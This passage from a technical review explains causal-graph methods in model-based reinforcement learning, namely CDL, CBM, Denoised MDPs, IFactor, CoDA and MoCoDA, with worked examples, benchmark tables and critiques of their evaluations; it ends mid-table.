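| Chemical, full graph | 99.1% | 97.7% | 91.7% | 79.4% |
| Manipulation | 90.2% | 84.4% | 61.2% | 45.9% |

The high accuracies in the chemical environment are weak evidence that a method has found the right graph, because almost all the candidate edges are absent. Each object has two position coordinates and a colour, so there are 30 state variables and 930 candidate edges. Wang and colleagues count only effects from one step to the next as true edges. In the chain, the objects' colours affect each other only within a step, so the true graph has no edges between objects. It has 40 edges, one from each state variable to itself and one from the action to each colour, so a method that drew no edges would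 score 95.7%.

The manipulation task has 552 candidate edges, from 24 possible causes (the 23 current variables and the action) to 23 next-step variables. CDL got about 54 of them wrong, and the mask about 86. CDL's precision, the share of its edges that are real, was 98.0%. Its precision and recall imply about 135 true edges, of which CDL found about 83 and missed about 52. It added only one or two false edges. The mask missed about 73 true edges and added about 12 false ones. For comparison, a graph in which every variable depends only on itself would be 80% accurate.

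Almost all of CDL's errors were thus missed dependencies. Wang and colleagues report that it found only some of the effects of the fixed and drifting cubes on the hand, the gripper and the red cube, because contact with those two cubes was infrequent.

In a third environment, a block-pushing world from Ke and colleagues, every variable depends on every other. Ke and colleagues had described it as a world where only heavier blocks affect lighter ones, but Wang and colleagues point out that lighter blocks also stop heavier ones, for example when a light block is against the wall. CDL and the mask both recovered this dense graph perfectly, so they had no advantage over a dense model. The problem may be common, since *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) found that few standard benchmark environments have globally sparse dynamics.

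### Why rare effects disappear

Suppose a switch is on or off with equal probability. At the next step, a lamp copies the switch with probability 0.9 and does the opposite with probability 0.1. Without knowing the switch, the best prediction for the lamp is 50:50. The CMI between switch and lamp is therefore

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

Now suppose that a loose wire connects the switch to the lamp in only 2% of states, and the lamp flickers at random in the rest. The agent can observe whether the wire is connected. The switch still provides 0.53 bits of information about the lamp when the wire is connected and none when it isn't, so the average is 0.02 × 0.53, or about 0.01 bits. CDL misses the edge if its threshold is 0.02 bits.

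*Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* reuses CDL's test in a framework called ECL. It sets the threshold to 0.02 in the chemical environment, 0.01 in the block-pushing environment and 0.002 in the manipulation task. The table shows how the highest and lowest of these thresholds would affect the lamp.

| Share of states with the wire connected | CMI (bits) | Edge found at 0.02? | Edge found at 0.002? |
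|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.53 | yes | yes |
| 10% | 0.053 | yes | yes |
| 2% | 0.011 | no | yes |
| 0.2% | 0.001 | no | no |

The answers are the same with natural logarithms, which make each CMI value about 30% smaller. More data of the same kind would not help, since the estimate would only get closer to 0.01 bits. The agent would have to collect data in which the wire is connected more often. The graph that CDL finds therefore depends on the agent's behaviour, even though the true graph does not.

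Prediction scores on similar data would not reveal the missing edge either. Omitting it increases the model's loss by an average of only 0.01 bits per step, because the wire is connected in only 2% of states. In those states, the loss increases by 0.53 bits. If the agent later works in a room where the wire stays connected, its model of the lamp will always be wrong. For a robot, rare states may matter most, as when its hand is about to hit an obstacle. Wang and colleagues suggest adding local dependencies to the global graph, and later methods learn graphs that vary with the state.

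### Whether a threshold is easier to set than a penalty

Wang and colleagues argue that the mask is hard to tune and that CDL "does not have a regularization parameter to tune". This is literally true, but CDL has a threshold, which they call an important hyperparameter in their appendix. The theorem doesn't give a way to choose this threshold, because it concerns exact independence, not small estimates.

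The threshold is easier to change than a penalty, because researchers can apply a new one to CMI values they already have instead of training the network again. The threshold also doesn't distort the full predictor, which trains without any pressure to drop inputs. But the lamp example applies equally to both methods, because each compares an average gain with a fixed number.

The reported accuracies also depend on the true graph, which an agent would not have. After training, Wang and colleagues tried a range of thresholds for each run and kept the one with the best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) against the true graph. They did the same for the mask's cutoff and chose the mask's penalty by graph accuracy. The comparison between the methods is therefore reasonably fair, but both would probably do worse if the true graph were unknown.

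The area under the ROC curve does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a method scores a random true edge above a random absent one. In the manipulation task, the mask scored 0.893 and CDL 0.805. CDL's figure is hard to interpret because it is almost exactly what one would get by ranking the edges above the threshold correctly and the rest at random. Perhaps the evaluation reduced CDL's scores to yes or no before ranking them. If not, the CMI values of the missed edges were indistinguishable from those of absent edges, and a lower threshold could not have recovered them without adding many false ones.

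The tests also condition on different variables. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) measures an edge's strength by the CMI given only the other parents. CDL uses the CMI given all other variables. This value is never larger, and it is smaller whenever a non-parent variable carries some of the same information, as the gauge did for the lever. A nearly redundant sensor can therefore push a real edge below CDL's threshold.

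### Predictions in and out of distribution

To test generalization, Wang and colleagues gave the models positions far outside the training range, for the objects in the chemical environment and the markers in the manipulation task. They then measured how well the models predicted the variables that these positions don't affect. All the methods were about equally accurate on states like those in training. On the shifted states, CDL remained about as accurate, while the accuracy of dense models fell by 60 to 90% in some of the complex environments. The mask still predicted well in the chemical environment but poorly in the manipulation task, where its graph was worse. One of the three CDL runs on that task had a false edge from a marker, and its predictions were also slightly less accurate.

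In the chemical collider, CDL predicted 97.3% of colours correctly before and after the shift. Neural Production Systems, an earlier model that selects a single parent for each variable according to the current state, fell from 88.0% to 35.7%. Selecting only one parent hurts its accuracy in a collider, where one object has many parents. Wang and colleagues also suggest that unfamiliar values can lead such a model to select the wrong parent.

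These comparisons depend on the size of the shift. In training, the positions in the chemical environment stayed within a few hundredths of zero, while the main test drew them from a distribution with standard deviation 1,000. The graph neural network, a dense model, matched CDL at a standard deviation of 100 in the collider and 10 in the other two graphs. But in the manipulation task, the graph neural network got much worse at a standard deviation of 1, which is enough to put many markers well off the table.

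The test also changes only variables that the correct model ignores, so it doesn't show how well CDL predicts when a real parent takes an unfamiliar value or a mechanism changes.

### Tests and masks since 2025

ECL allows a closer comparison, because it can derive its graph with either CDL's test or a mask. It first trains a dense model and a graph, then explores with a policy that favours actions whose effects are clearer under the graph than under the dense model. The new data serve to correct the graph. These are the F1 scores in the chemical environment, where 1 is perfect:

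| | Chain | Collider | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Mask | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| ECL with CDL's test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| ECL with a mask | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GRADER | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

GRADER, a 2022 method that uses a different independence test, scored best on the full graph but no better than the plain mask on the other two. Within ECL, CDL's test beat the mask on every graph, but its lead on the full graph was only 0.04, compared with 0.09 without ECL. Better data may therefore matter as much as the choice between test and mask. The evidence for this is weak. The figures for CDL and the plain mask match the 2022 figures, including standard deviations, to within 0.01, so they are probably the old results and not new runs. ECL's own figures come from four seeds.

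In the manipulation task, ECL with CDL's test recovered around 90% of the true graph, about as much as CDL had. This suggests that ECL's exploration did not solve the problem of rare contacts, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

Other recent methods treat the choice between learned masks and independence tests as a practical matter. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learns interactions between objects from images, offers both as options within the same model. *CausalGDP* (2026) derives its masks from NOTEARS, an algorithm that finds a graph by continuous optimization, citing ease of implementation. Its masks hold values between 0 and 1, so a weak influence stays in the model at reduced strength instead of being removed by a cutoff.

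Minimizing prediction error alone does little to make a model learn the right graph. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) trained the same model with and without a sparsity penalty and counted the wrong edges. Without the penalty, the prediction error rose only from 0.00029 to 0.00035, but the average number of wrong edges rose from 1.4 to 16.4, because the model connected every pair of objects. The penalty alone was not enough for a transformer, another type of network, which still had 11.2 wrong edges with the penalty, compared with 16.8 without it.

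## CBM: deciding which state variables an agent can ignore

A dynamics graph also helps to decide which variables an agent can leave out of its state. The reduced state is called a state abstraction. It can make a task faster to learn because the policy has fewer inputs, and it prevents the policy from learning spurious correlations with the omitted variables. CDL derives one abstraction from its graph and uses it for every task. Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), a 2024 successor to CDL, derives a different abstraction for each task.

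### CDL's three classes of variable

CDL classifies variables by their paths in the graph. The ancestors of a variable are all the nodes with a directed path leading to it, over any number of time steps, and its descendants are all the nodes it leads to. Wang and colleagues define three classes:

- Controllable variables are descendants of the action.
- Action-relevant variables are ancestors of a controllable variable but are not controllable themselves.
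- Action-irrelevant variables are all the rest.

CDL keeps the controllable and action-relevant variables and drops the action-irrelevant ones. For example, the room with two doors and a clock could also contain a lamp that lights up when door A is open, a trolley that a timer drives back and forth past door A, sometimes blocking it, and a counter that records the trolley's trips.

| Variable | Parents, apart from its own current value | Class |
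|---|---|---|
| Door A | action, trolley | controllable |
| Door B | action | controllable |
| Lamp | door A | controllable |
| Trolley | none | action-relevant |
| Trip counter | trolley | action-irrelevant |
| Clock | none | action-irrelevant |

The robot never touches the lamp, but its action affects the lamp in two steps, through door A. The counter depends on the trolley, but nothing else depends on the counter.

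Dropping the action-irrelevant variables does not make the remaining ones harder to predict. If the clock were a parent of door A, it would be an ancestor of a controllable variable, and so it would be action-relevant. The transition probability for the variables that CDL keeps is therefore

p(controllable′ | controllable, action-relevant, a) · p(action-relevant′ | action-relevant)

Wang and colleagues tested this abstraction on tasks such as lifting a cube and stacking it on another. The agent learned to predict the reward from the reduced state and planned with the learned dynamics. CDL learned the tasks from less experience than the dense models, which used the full state. It also learned faster than the sparsity mask, which produced a less accurate graph and so included some action-irrelevant variables in the abstraction.

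One wrong edge can change the abstraction. A false edge from the clock to door A would make the clock action-relevant and add a useless input. A missing edge from the trolley to door A does more harm, because the abstraction then omits the trolley and the agent can't tell when the door is blocked.

### Tasks that this abstraction cannot solve

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for opening door A when the clock shows 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. CDL drops the clock, so the reduced state looks the same at 1 pm and 2 pm. The agent can only learn the average reward for opening the door over all the hours it has tried, so it cannot choose the right time.

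Wang and colleagues give this example and claim only that the abstraction works for "actively-accomplishable" tasks, whose reward depends only on controllable and action-relevant variables. If a task involves an extra variable, such as a goal position that changes, the agent must receive it separately. They argue that a reward function could use any variable, so an abstraction that worked for every possible task couldn't drop any of them. They also assume that rewards rarely depend on action-irrelevant variables in practice.

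The second claim is doubtful. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) points out that a car can't change a traffic light, so CDL would drop the light and the car couldn't obey it. The paper, whose authors include several of CDL's creators, also criticises CDL's abstraction for keeping too much. A robot that only has to open door B doesn't need door A, the lamp or the trolley, but CDL keeps all three.

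### CBM keeps the reward's causal ancestors

CBM addresses both problems by learning which variables affect the reward. It finds them with the same kind of test as CDL, with the reward in place of a next-step variable. It then keeps the reward's parents and all their ancestors in the dynamics graph, and drops every other variable. In the example room, this gives:

| Task | CDL keeps | CBM keeps |
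|---|---|---|
| Open door B | both doors, lamp, trolley | door B |
| Open door A | both doors, lamp, trolley | door A, trolley |
| Open door A at 1 pm | both doors, lamp, trolley | door A, trolley, clock |

The sufficiency of CBM's rule follows from a 2020 theorem about bisimulation. A bisimulation groups states together if, for every action, they give the same reward and lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, so treating the states in a group as one loses nothing that matters for the task. Grouping states by the values of the reward's ancestors gives a bisimulation. The reward at any future step depends only on its parents at that step, and those depend only on their own parents one step earlier, which are also ancestors of the reward. All future rewards therefore depend only on the ancestors' current values and the agent's actions.

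Wang and colleagues call the result the minimal abstraction that preserves optimal values. The theorem they cite shows that this set of variables is sufficient, but not that it is the smallest possible abstraction. A bisimulation can also merge values of a single variable, whereas CBM can only keep or drop whole variables. For example, if only red earns a reward and the other colours behave alike, a bisimulation can treat those other colours as one value.

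CBM learns the reward's parents from the agent's own experience, which may not yet include the relevant situations. In the Stack task, for example, the reward for lining up a block with the fixed block below it counts only once the robot has lifted the block. Until then, the reward test can't detect that the fixed block's position matters. CBM therefore updates the abstraction as learning proceeds, and when it changes, CBM resets the policy and retrains it on stored data.

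The other difficulty comes from using a global graph. If any block on a crowded table can knock into any other, the graph connects them all, even if they rarely collide. The reward's ancestors then include every block, so the abstraction removes none of them.

### Scoring candidates instead of predicting a value

CBM also replaces CDL's explicit dynamics model with an implicit, or energy-based, one. CDL's network takes the current state and action and predicts the next value of a state variable. CBM's network takes the state, the action and a candidate for that value, and outputs a score. To make a prediction, CBM draws 8,192 random candidates for each variable and picks the one with the highest score.

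The reason for the change is that contact can make an object's motion jump from zero. A block stays still if a robot's hand stops a millimetre short of it but moves if the hand goes slightly further. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which explicit networks trained on limited data fitted a smooth curve across such jumps. An explicit model may therefore predict slight movement before the hand reaches the block. An implicit model's prediction can jump from one high-scoring candidate to another without passing through the values between them.

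Training presents the network with the true next value and 512 random alternatives. If g is the score, training minimises

−log [ e^g(true value) / sum of e^g over the true value and the alternatives ]

The loss is small when the true value scores far above the others. To test for an edge from a variable sⱼ, CBM trains one scorer with all the inputs and another without sⱼ. The difference between their scores measures how much information sⱼ adds. In an earlier method, a separate network learned this difference, but Wang and colleagues found that it kept using the other inputs and gave positive estimates even when sⱼ added no information.

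The test needs alternative values that the scorer rates as plausible without sⱼ, and CBM gets them by drawing values at random and giving more weight to the plausible ones. The estimate goes wrong for variables that are almost deterministic, such as the position of a block that nobody touches, because the plausible range is so small that hardly any draw falls inside it. CBM therefore penalises high scores and steep changes in score, which widens the range.

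Implicit prediction is slower than explicit prediction, but in this test it was more accurate when given enough candidates. On 25,000 transitions in a block environment with 47 state variables, the explicit model took 6 seconds and had an average error of 0.09. The implicit model took 163 seconds with 8,192 candidates and had an error of 0.05. With 2,048 candidates it took 48 seconds and had an error of 0.06, and with 256 its error was 0.17.

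### How well CBM works

Wang and colleagues compared the two types of model on the same data in two simulated robot environments. One contained blocks for the Pick and Stack tasks. The other contained an L-shaped tool for a longer task, Series, in which the robot must use the tool to pull a distant block closer, then pick it up and place it in a container. The table shows the percentage of dynamics edges that each model classified correctly, and the percentage of variables it correctly classified as ones to keep or drop, averaged over three seeds.

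| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics graph, blocks | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Variables, Pick | 53.2% | 95.7% |
| Variables, Stack | 59.6% | 95.7% |
| Dynamics graph, tool | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Variables, Series | 80.0% | 98.8% |

In Pick, the explicit model classified about 25 of the 47 variables correctly, and the implicit model about 45. A difference of three percentage points in the accuracy of the graph became a difference of more than 40 in the accuracy of the abstraction, probably because a false edge into one of the reward's ancestors adds a variable along with all of that variable's ancestors.

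Two features of this test favour high scores. Wang and colleagues supplied the reward's true parents, so the errors come only from the dynamics graph. They also chose the penalty strengths partly by graph accuracy, which requires knowing the true graph. Like CDL, the implicit models tended to miss necessary influences that occur rarely. The explicit models relied more on spurious correlations.

To test task learning, they trained policies with SAC on Pick, Stack, Series and two simulated walking and running tasks, Walker and Cheetah. They added 20 distractor variables computed from the robot's action and 20 filled with random noise, none of which affected anything else. They compared CBM with agents given the full state, the true minimal abstraction (the oracle), or CDL's abstraction, for which they also used an implicit dynamics model. They ran each method with five seeds.

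CBM learned at least as fast as CDL on every task and came close to the oracle on Pick, Cheetah and Walker. Its advantage was larger on harder tasks. On Walker, almost every method reached a reward of about 1,000 within 20,000 episodes. On Series, the agent with the full state learned only to grasp the tool and reached a reward of about 200 in 40,000 episodes, while CBM learned much faster. The gap on Stack was similarly large. Wang and colleagues plot most of these results as learning curves without giving numbers, so the speed-up is hard to quantify. The comparison with CDL also partly reflects the choice of distractors, because CDL has to keep the 20 variables computed from the action, which are controllable by definition.

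The trained policies were then tested again with random noise in place of every variable irrelevant to Pick and Stack. Only CBM and the oracle performed about as well as before. CDL's policies got worse because they still received some of the altered variables. As in CDL's own tests, the shift affected only variables that a correct abstraction ignores.

CBM's other claimed advantage is that its dynamics model can be reused. The dynamics are the same for every task in an environment, so the agent can learn them once and then learn only a reward model for each new task. In the block environment, CBM trained the dynamics model on 2 million transitions from scripted policies, then used it for both Pick and Stack without further training. For the other three tasks, CBM learned the dynamics from scratch alongside the policy, so the evidence for reuse comes from two tasks with the same blocks.

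### Denoised MDPs: dividing a state learned from images

CBM needs a list of state variables, and an agent with a camera has only pixels. A separate line of work trains a network to compress images into a few groups of numbers and gives each group a different role. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Denoised MDPs*, a different team from CBM's, divide information by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. Their example is a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight:

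| | Affects the reward | Doesn't affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | the curtain | a bird that the curtain scares away |
| Uncontrollable | the weather | a distant plane |

The best action is to open the curtain whatever the weather, so the agent can ignore everything except the curtain. Formally, the model has three groups of latent variables, meaning variables that the network infers from the images:

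- x′ depends on x and the action.
- y′ depends only on y.
- z′ can depend on x′, y′, z and the action, but affects neither x nor y.
- The reward is rₓ(x) + r_y(y).

The agent only needs x. Its expected total reward is the expected sum of the rₓ terms plus the expected sum of the r_y terms. No action can change the second sum, so maximising the total is the same as maximising the part that depends on x.

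This argument requires the total reward to be the sum of the two rewards. The condition fails for a traffic light, because the penalty for driving on depends on both the light and the car. The model must put the light into x, even though the driver can't control it. So x contains whatever interacts with the agent's choices, which is more than "controllable and reward-relevant" suggests. If the robot gets a bonus whenever the sun shines, regardless of what it does, CBM keeps the sun because the reward depends on it, but a Denoised MDP can drop it. Dropping it doesn't change which action is best, but the agent can no longer predict its total reward.

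The equations alone do not determine the division, because a model that puts everything into x also satisfies them. Wang and colleagues therefore penalize information in x more heavily than information in the other groups. In one of their environments the penalty weight is eight times as large, so the network moves whatever it can out of x.

They tested the method on three simulated control tasks with distractors added to the images, averaging over five runs. With a video playing in the background, agents using a Denoised MDP scored 598 on average, compared with 407 for Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), which separates reward-relevant from irrelevant information, and 228 for Dreamer, a world model that compresses the whole image without dividing it. Without distractors, Dreamer did slightly better than the Denoised MDP (849 against 801). These experiments used a simpler version of the model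 without z, which trained faster and sometimes performed better. That version removes uncontrollable information but keeps things like the bird.

Results for Denoised MDPs vary across later comparisons. In *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), they performed only moderately under distraction and had higher variance. In CBM's Stack experiment, a version adapted to named variables wrongly dropped almost everything the arm could move. The CBM paper attributes this to the assumption that the groups of variables evolve independently, which fails because the arm also moves the irrelevant blocks. This explanation fits the version without z better than the full model, in which z can depend on x.

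### IFactor: when the division can be recovered

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, propose IFactor, which allows the groups to influence each other. It also divides variables by control and reward, but defines both through the graph. A variable is controllable if it has a direct edge from the previous action, and reward-relevant if it has a directed path to the reward. Their modified CartPole, with a second cart and pole moving at random and a light that the agent can dim, contains all four groups:

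| Example | Direct edge from the action | Path to the reward | What its next value can depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | yes | yes | reward-relevant groups, action |
| Pole angle | no | yes | reward-relevant groups |
| Light | yes | no | all groups, action |
| Second cart and pole | no | no | all groups |

The pole counts as uncontrollable because the agent's push moves the cart first and affects the pole only at the next step. Under CDL's definition, however, the pole is controllable because it is a descendant of the action.

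The policy receives both reward-relevant groups, which is CBM's ancestor rule applied to learned variables. Liu and colleagues present this as a correction to Denoised MDPs, arguing that a driver needs to know about other cars and the weather as well as the car's own speed. The two methods differ less than this suggests, because a Denoised MDP has to put other cars into x if they react to the driver. Liu and colleagues also claim that their two groups are the minimum needed for a good policy, but the sunshine bonus is a counterexample, because it affects the reward and the agent doesn't need it to choose an action.

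IFactor's main theoretical contribution is a proof that its four groups are identifiable, meaning that each learned group maps one-to-one to the true group if the assumptions hold. The model may mix variables within a group but not across groups, so it keeps the cart separate from the light. The proof requires that observations and future rewards together determine all the latent variables, that the mapping between them is smooth and varies enough (a linear one fails), and that no variable affects another within a time step.

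Liu and colleagues tested the claim on simulated data that met these conditions, with two variables in each group. They measured how well the true groups predicted the learned ones, and vice versa, on a scale where 1 is perfect. IFactor scored 0.98 in both directions, compared with 0.34 and 0.37 for Denoised MDPs. The data met IFactor's assumptions and violated those of Denoised MDPs, so the result confirms the theorem but is little evidence of how well IFactor would work on images from a real camera.

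The experiments also used RoboDesk, a simulated desk where a robot presses a button to turn a television screen green, with a flickering light and a shaking camera as distractors. IFactor did about as well as Denoised MDPs and better than the other methods. A policy that received both reward-relevant groups of state variables did better than policies that received only the controllable reward-relevant group or all four groups.

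However, IFactor classified the greenness of the screen as irrelevant to the reward, although the reward directly measures greenness. Liu and colleagues explain that greenness adds no information once the model knows the positions of the arm and the button. As with the lever and the gauge, the policy works while the button controls the screen. If somebody disconnected the two, the agent would keep pressing the button even though the screen didn't change, because its policy ignores greenness.

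### Tests from 2026

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar four-way division to a large pretrained world model. It leaves the model's image encoder unchanged and trains a new layer that sorts the encoder's output into four groups. Only the two controllable groups receive the action, and the two reward-relevant groups have to predict the reward. On tasks without distractors, the divided model scored 14% higher than the original. Changing the background mainly affected the two groups that are not reward-relevant, as intended.

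*CF-JEPA* (2026) uses only the split between controllable and uncontrollable information, which it learns without reward data. The uncontrollable part evolves separately, and the agent plans with the controllable part alone. According to the paper, this works for background pixels and noise but can't handle things that interfere with the task, such as an object blocking the camera's view. In the example room, such a model would have no suitable category for the trolley, which the robot can't control but which determines whether door A will open.

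## CoDA: recombining experience when objects do not interact

CBM can't simplify a table where any block can knock into any other, but most of the time the blocks are not touching. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*, Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) use those times to create extra training data. If two objects are not affecting each other, their method, Counterfactual Data Augmentation (CoDA), combines one object's motion from one recorded step with the other's from another step. This produces a step that never happened but could have, without having to predict the next state.

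### The local causal model

CoDA's example is a robot with two arms. Its dynamics graph has four inputs (each arm's state and action) and two outputs (each arm's next state), so there are eight possible edges. If the arms could never touch, each arm's next state would depend only on its own state and action, and the graph would have four edges. But the arms can touch, so the global graph has all eight.

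A global graph includes every influence that ever occurs, however rarely, so in most practical scenes it is complete or nearly complete. Pitis and colleagues quote the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark that "there are (almost) no true zeros". The global graph was similarly dense in the block-pushing world where CDL had no advantage over a dense model.

A local causal model is the global model restricted to a set L of states and actions. The functions that determine the next state stay the same, but some of their inputs may have no effect anywhere in L, and the local graph omits the corresponding edges. If L is the set of situations in which the arms are too far apart to touch, the graph splits into two parts, one for each arm. This is close to Boutilier et al.'s context-specific independence, extended to continuous variables.

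A variable that has the same value throughout L can't have any edges in the local graph, so shrinking L never adds edges and often removes some. A region with a single state and action has no edges. To avoid this, CoDA uses the graph of a small neighbourhood around each state and action. An edge is present if a slight change in the input would change the output, which for smooth dynamics means that the partial derivative is not zero. The local mask is a table of ones and zeros that records which edges are present.

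### How a swap works

CoDA starts from two recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. It then takes five steps:

1. Compute the local mask of each transition.
2. Find the connected components of each mask, which are groups of variables and actions with no edges between one group and another.
3. Choose at random a component, or a union of several, that is separate from everything else in both transitions.
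4. Copy the first transition and replace the chosen part (its state, action and next state) with the same part of the second.
5. Compute the mask of the new state and action. Keep the new transition if the chosen part is still separate, and discard it otherwise.

For example, suppose two robot arms slide along a shared rail and can collide if they start a step less than 15 cm apart. The positions below are in centimetres.

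| | Left arm | Right arm | Starting distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition 1 | 20 → 25 | 80 → 75 | 60 | recorded |
| Transition 2 | 0 → 5 | 30 → 35 | 30 | recorded |
| Left arm from 2, right arm from 1 | 0 → 5 | 80 → 75 | 80 | kept |
| Left arm from 1, right arm from 2 | 20 → 25 | 30 → 35 | 10 | discarded |

Both halves of the last row come from steps without contact, but combining them puts the arms 10 cm apart. At that distance one arm might have blocked the other, so the recorded movements may no longer be right, and only step 5 detects this.

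The new transition also needs its own reward, because the reward may depend on both arms. Pitis and colleagues gave the agent the true reward function in one experiment and trained a network to predict the reward in another.

They also point out that some common techniques are special cases of the same idea. In hindsight experience replay, an agent that fails to reach its goal relabels the attempt as if the place it reached had been the goal. This is valid because the goal has no effect on the physics. Likewise, a researcher can change the textures in a robot's camera images because textures don't affect how objects move. Both techniques use independencies that hold everywhere, whereas CoDA also uses ones that hold only in some situations.

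### How much data, and when a swap is invalid

If the agent has n independent transitions from the same region L, and the local graph has m components, it can take each component's part from any of the n transitions, which gives nᵐ combinations. Pitis and colleagues give an example with four moving shapes and 2,000 recorded transitions, 80% of them without collisions. The 1,600 collision-free transitions give up to 1,600⁴ combinations, about 6.5 trillion.

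That number overstates the gain, because the agent still has only 1,600 examples of how each shape moves. Recombination adds only new combinations of these examples, which removes accidental correlations between the shapes, such as two of them always being on the same side. A dynamics model trained on 2,000 original transitions soon overfitted, but adding 35,000 recombined transitions prevented the overfitting and greatly reduced the error on new data. Swapping shapes without regard to collisions helped only a little.

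Matching masks do not guarantee a valid swap. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of which is icy. Suppose the state records the floor type and the robot's movement. The floor is the same throughout each room, so within either room it has no edge to the movement, and the two form separate components. A swap could therefore pair a long slide across the ice with the dry floor. Step 5 would accept the result because the floor and the movement are separate in the dry room too, even though the function that determines the movement differs between the rooms.

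Pitis and colleagues prove that two components are independent over the union of two regions exactly when they are independent in each region and each component follows the same function in both. Their algorithm checks only the masks, so they must assume the functions match. This assumption is safe for balls that move the same way all over a table, but less safe when the physics varies from place to place.

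CoDA transitions are only partly counterfactual in the strict sense, which requires all the chance events of the original case to stay the same. The part that comes from the first recording fits this definition, because its inputs and chance events are unchanged. The swapped part comes with the chance events of another moment. It is a fair sample of what could have happened to that object, which is enough for training an agent, but it is not necessarily what would have happened.

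CoDA also makes collisions rarer in the enlarged dataset than in the original, because it can't recombine objects that are colliding. The experiments therefore always combine real and recombined transitions.

### Results with learned and hand-written masks

CoDA needs a mask for every transition. Pitis and colleagues learn these masks with a transformer, a network that computes each output as a weighted mixture of its inputs. They train it to predict the next state, multiply its attention weights (the mixing weights) across layers, and count an edge as present if the result exceeds a threshold.

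In the first test, the agent played a version of Pong with three objects (two paddles and a ball). It had to learn from a fixed dataset, without playing any further games. The comparison includes Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), implemented here as an ensemble of seven networks that learned the dynamics and generated one predicted transition for each real one. All the agents used the TD3 algorithm, and the table gives their mean success over ten runs.

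| Real transitions | Real data only | With MBPO | With CoDA, 1 per real transition | With CoDA, 3 per real transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

With 50,000 transitions, CoDA did slightly better than the plain agent with 100,000, which supports the claim that it at least doubles the effective amount of data. Its advantage shrank from about 30 points with the smallest dataset to about 10 with the largest. The ratio of recombined to real data made little difference.

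Pitis and colleagues also used the mask-finding transformer as an ordinary dynamics model to generate new transitions. With 250,000 transitions, this reduced success from 78.2 to 44.2. The network was therefore too inaccurate to predict the next state, though it could still identify which objects were separate. This is the best evidence for their argument that knowing when objects interact is useful even without a good model of how they interact.

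Their second test used Spriteworld, a simulated world of moving shapes that collide, in which the agent had to bring between one and four shapes to target positions. The simulator can provide the true mask, so they could measure how much mistakes in the learned mask hurt performance. CoDA with the true mask always did best. With the learned mask, it did better than the plain agent but worse than with the true one, by a margin Pitis and colleagues call sizable. The learning curves come from only three runs.

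In the third test, a simulated robot arm had to push a block to a target or slide two pucks to theirs. Here the researchers wrote the mask by hand, treating the gripper and an object as separate whenever they were more than 10 cm apart. Agents that already used hindsight experience replay needed about half as much experience when they also used CoDA. The blocks are only 5 cm wide, so the rule misses many moments when the gripper and the object are separate, but this does little harm because CoDA only loses some possible swaps. Wrongly treating objects as separate is worse, because CoDA can then produce a puck that shoots across the table with nothing near it. The robot-arm results show that recombination works when a person supplies the structure, but they don't test whether an agent can learn that structure.

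### MoCoDA: objects with a shared cause

CoDA has nothing to swap when a robot sweeps two boxes with a long hook. The hook can move either box, so it is a parent of both, and the hook, the boxes and the action form a single component. *MoCoDA* (Pitis, Creager and colleagues, 2022) removes this limitation by learning a dynamics model that predicts each variable from its local parents only.

The method first generates new combinations of states and actions, then predicts the next state of each with the learned model, and finally trains the agent on the resulting transitions together with the real data. Learning the dynamics lets the method handle overlapping parents, and generating the combinations gives control over which situations the agent practises.

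The model has to be able to handle the combinations. A model that predicts box 1 from the hook, the action and box 1 needs training data with similar values of those three, wherever box 2 was. MoCoDA therefore fits a separate probability distribution to each set of parents. It might first draw the hook, the action and box 1 from one distribution, then draw box 2 from another, given the hook and the action already drawn. Every parent set then resembles the data, but the two boxes can appear together in positions that never occurred in the data.

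A theorem for worlds with finitely many states compares how many transitions guarantee a given accuracy. Leaving out the shared terms, the number grows as |S|²|A| for a dense model, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a locally factored model with k equally large mechanisms and m local regions, it grows as

m · k² · (|S|²|A| / m²)^(1/k)

With a million states, a thousand actions, three mechanisms and one region, the dense figure is 10¹⁵ and the factored figure is about 900,000. With eight regions, the factored figure roughly doubles to 1.8 million. The formula assumes that the parent sets overlap little and that the data cover them evenly. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that the number of regions can also grow exponentially with the number of mechanisms.

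The MoCoDA paper argues that a policy does not inherit the dynamics model's ability to generalize. Two billiard balls that are far apart don't affect each other now, but a player has to consider that they may collide three shots later. Over many steps, nearly everything can depend on everything else. MoCoDA therefore uses the dynamics model to create unfamiliar situations and trains the policy on them directly.

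In a small navigation task, an agent moves about a square, and its dataset lacks journeys through the middle. On data like those in training, the dense model had the lowest error (0.14, compared with 0.23 for the locally factored model). On MoCoDA's new combinations, the dense model's error rose to 0.95 and the factored model's only to 0.33. An agent trained with the offline algorithm TD3-BC took an average of 40.0 steps to cross the square diagonally with the original data, 21.0 with MoCoDA's and 21.4 with CoDA's. MoCoDA had little advantage over CoDA on this task, where most situations have no overlapping parents.

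In the harder task, the robot had a million recorded transitions from sweeping exactly one of two boxes to the side of a table, and had to sweep both to the same side. These are the success rates, averaged over three runs, for two offline algorithms:

| Training data | BCQ | TD3-BC |
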